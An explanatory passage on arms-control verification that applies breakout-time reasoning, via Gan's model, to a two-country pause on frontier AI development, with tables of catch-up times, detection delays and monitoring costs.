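Officials in the 1970s had spoken of "adequate" verification, which Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks a few surviving nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack will worry little about small violations, while someone who thinks deterrence is fragile will want to check every detail. People using Nitze's version can still disagree about which breaches are significant, but it adds a question about time that they can try to answer with numbers.

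American officials tracked Iran's "breakout time", how long the country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated it at about a year under the deal and at one or two weeks by 2024, when a response that took a month would have come too late. The heavy-water overrun had no real effect on this figure, but the stock of 60% uranium reduced it sharply.

### How quickly an AI pause could fail

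Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. In the main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their models more capable but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes work on capabilities.

The detection delay, *D*, is the time the leader takes to discover this. The response delay, *ℓ*, is the time it then needs to restart its own development. The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The leader keeps its lead if

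*D* + *ℓ* < catch-up time

or if the pause was due to end before the follower could catch up anyway.

When the pause starts, the follower is only six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. In the model, 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from learning from the leader's work. The follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own research.

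The catch-up time then falls, even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating after one year has twice the research capacity it had when the pause began, and one that starts after two years has four times as much. The follower is still as far behind the leader, but it would catch up in 8.61 months if it started cheating after one year and in 5.74 months if it started after two. The catch-up time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its learning from the leader.

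Suppose the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, at month 22. The follower overtook the leader at about month 20.6, so it has been ahead for about six weeks before the leader can begin to respond. If the follower had cheated from the start, the same detection delay would have left the leader two months to restart.

Responding to an ambiguous finding takes even longer. For example, a sensor might raise an alarm two months after the cheating begins. If the leader then spends a month on consultation, two on a focused investigation, one on a more revealing test and one on restarting, the whole process takes seven months.

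| Month of the pause when cheating begins | Catch-up time in months | Months to spare after a seven-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 | None: 1.26 months too late |

Gan also asks whether the countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, and 1.0 if both end up racing. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. By the deterrence condition given earlier, the chance of timely detection has to be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. At that minimum, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that fears irrational or overconfident rivals would want much more monitoring.

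As the catch-up time shrinks, the leader needs faster and more expensive monitoring to keep the same chance of timely detection. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement is never worth having. With a response delay of one month, that point comes after 14.8 months.

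### How far to trust the model

Gan chose illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a forecasting group's judgements. The lag is close to what American and British testers found for Chinese models, but the share of progress that comes from learning from the leader is calculated by the model rather than measured. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from it, it would catch up in only 4.4 months from the start.

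The model also assumes that every alarm is true. Real verifiers would spend time sorting out false ones, which would lengthen the detection delay. The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause falls behind but still reaches the most advanced level of AI first.

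The exact dates therefore deserve little confidence. The general warning is more reliable because it depends only on a growing stock of chips and a follower that can use them. Negotiators could respond by limiting new chips as well as training, or by requiring faster detection each year. Gan finds that a verified promise to do equal safety research would also help, extending the 18.9 months to 25.5 by making cooperation safer and so more valuable.

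The emergency shutdown that Baker and colleagues describe would become more useful as the pause went on. If the follower had to switch off a suspicious cluster during an investigation, it could make no further progress there, and the leader would have more time to examine the evidence. But the follower would have to agree to this before the pause began, and a hidden cluster would keep running.
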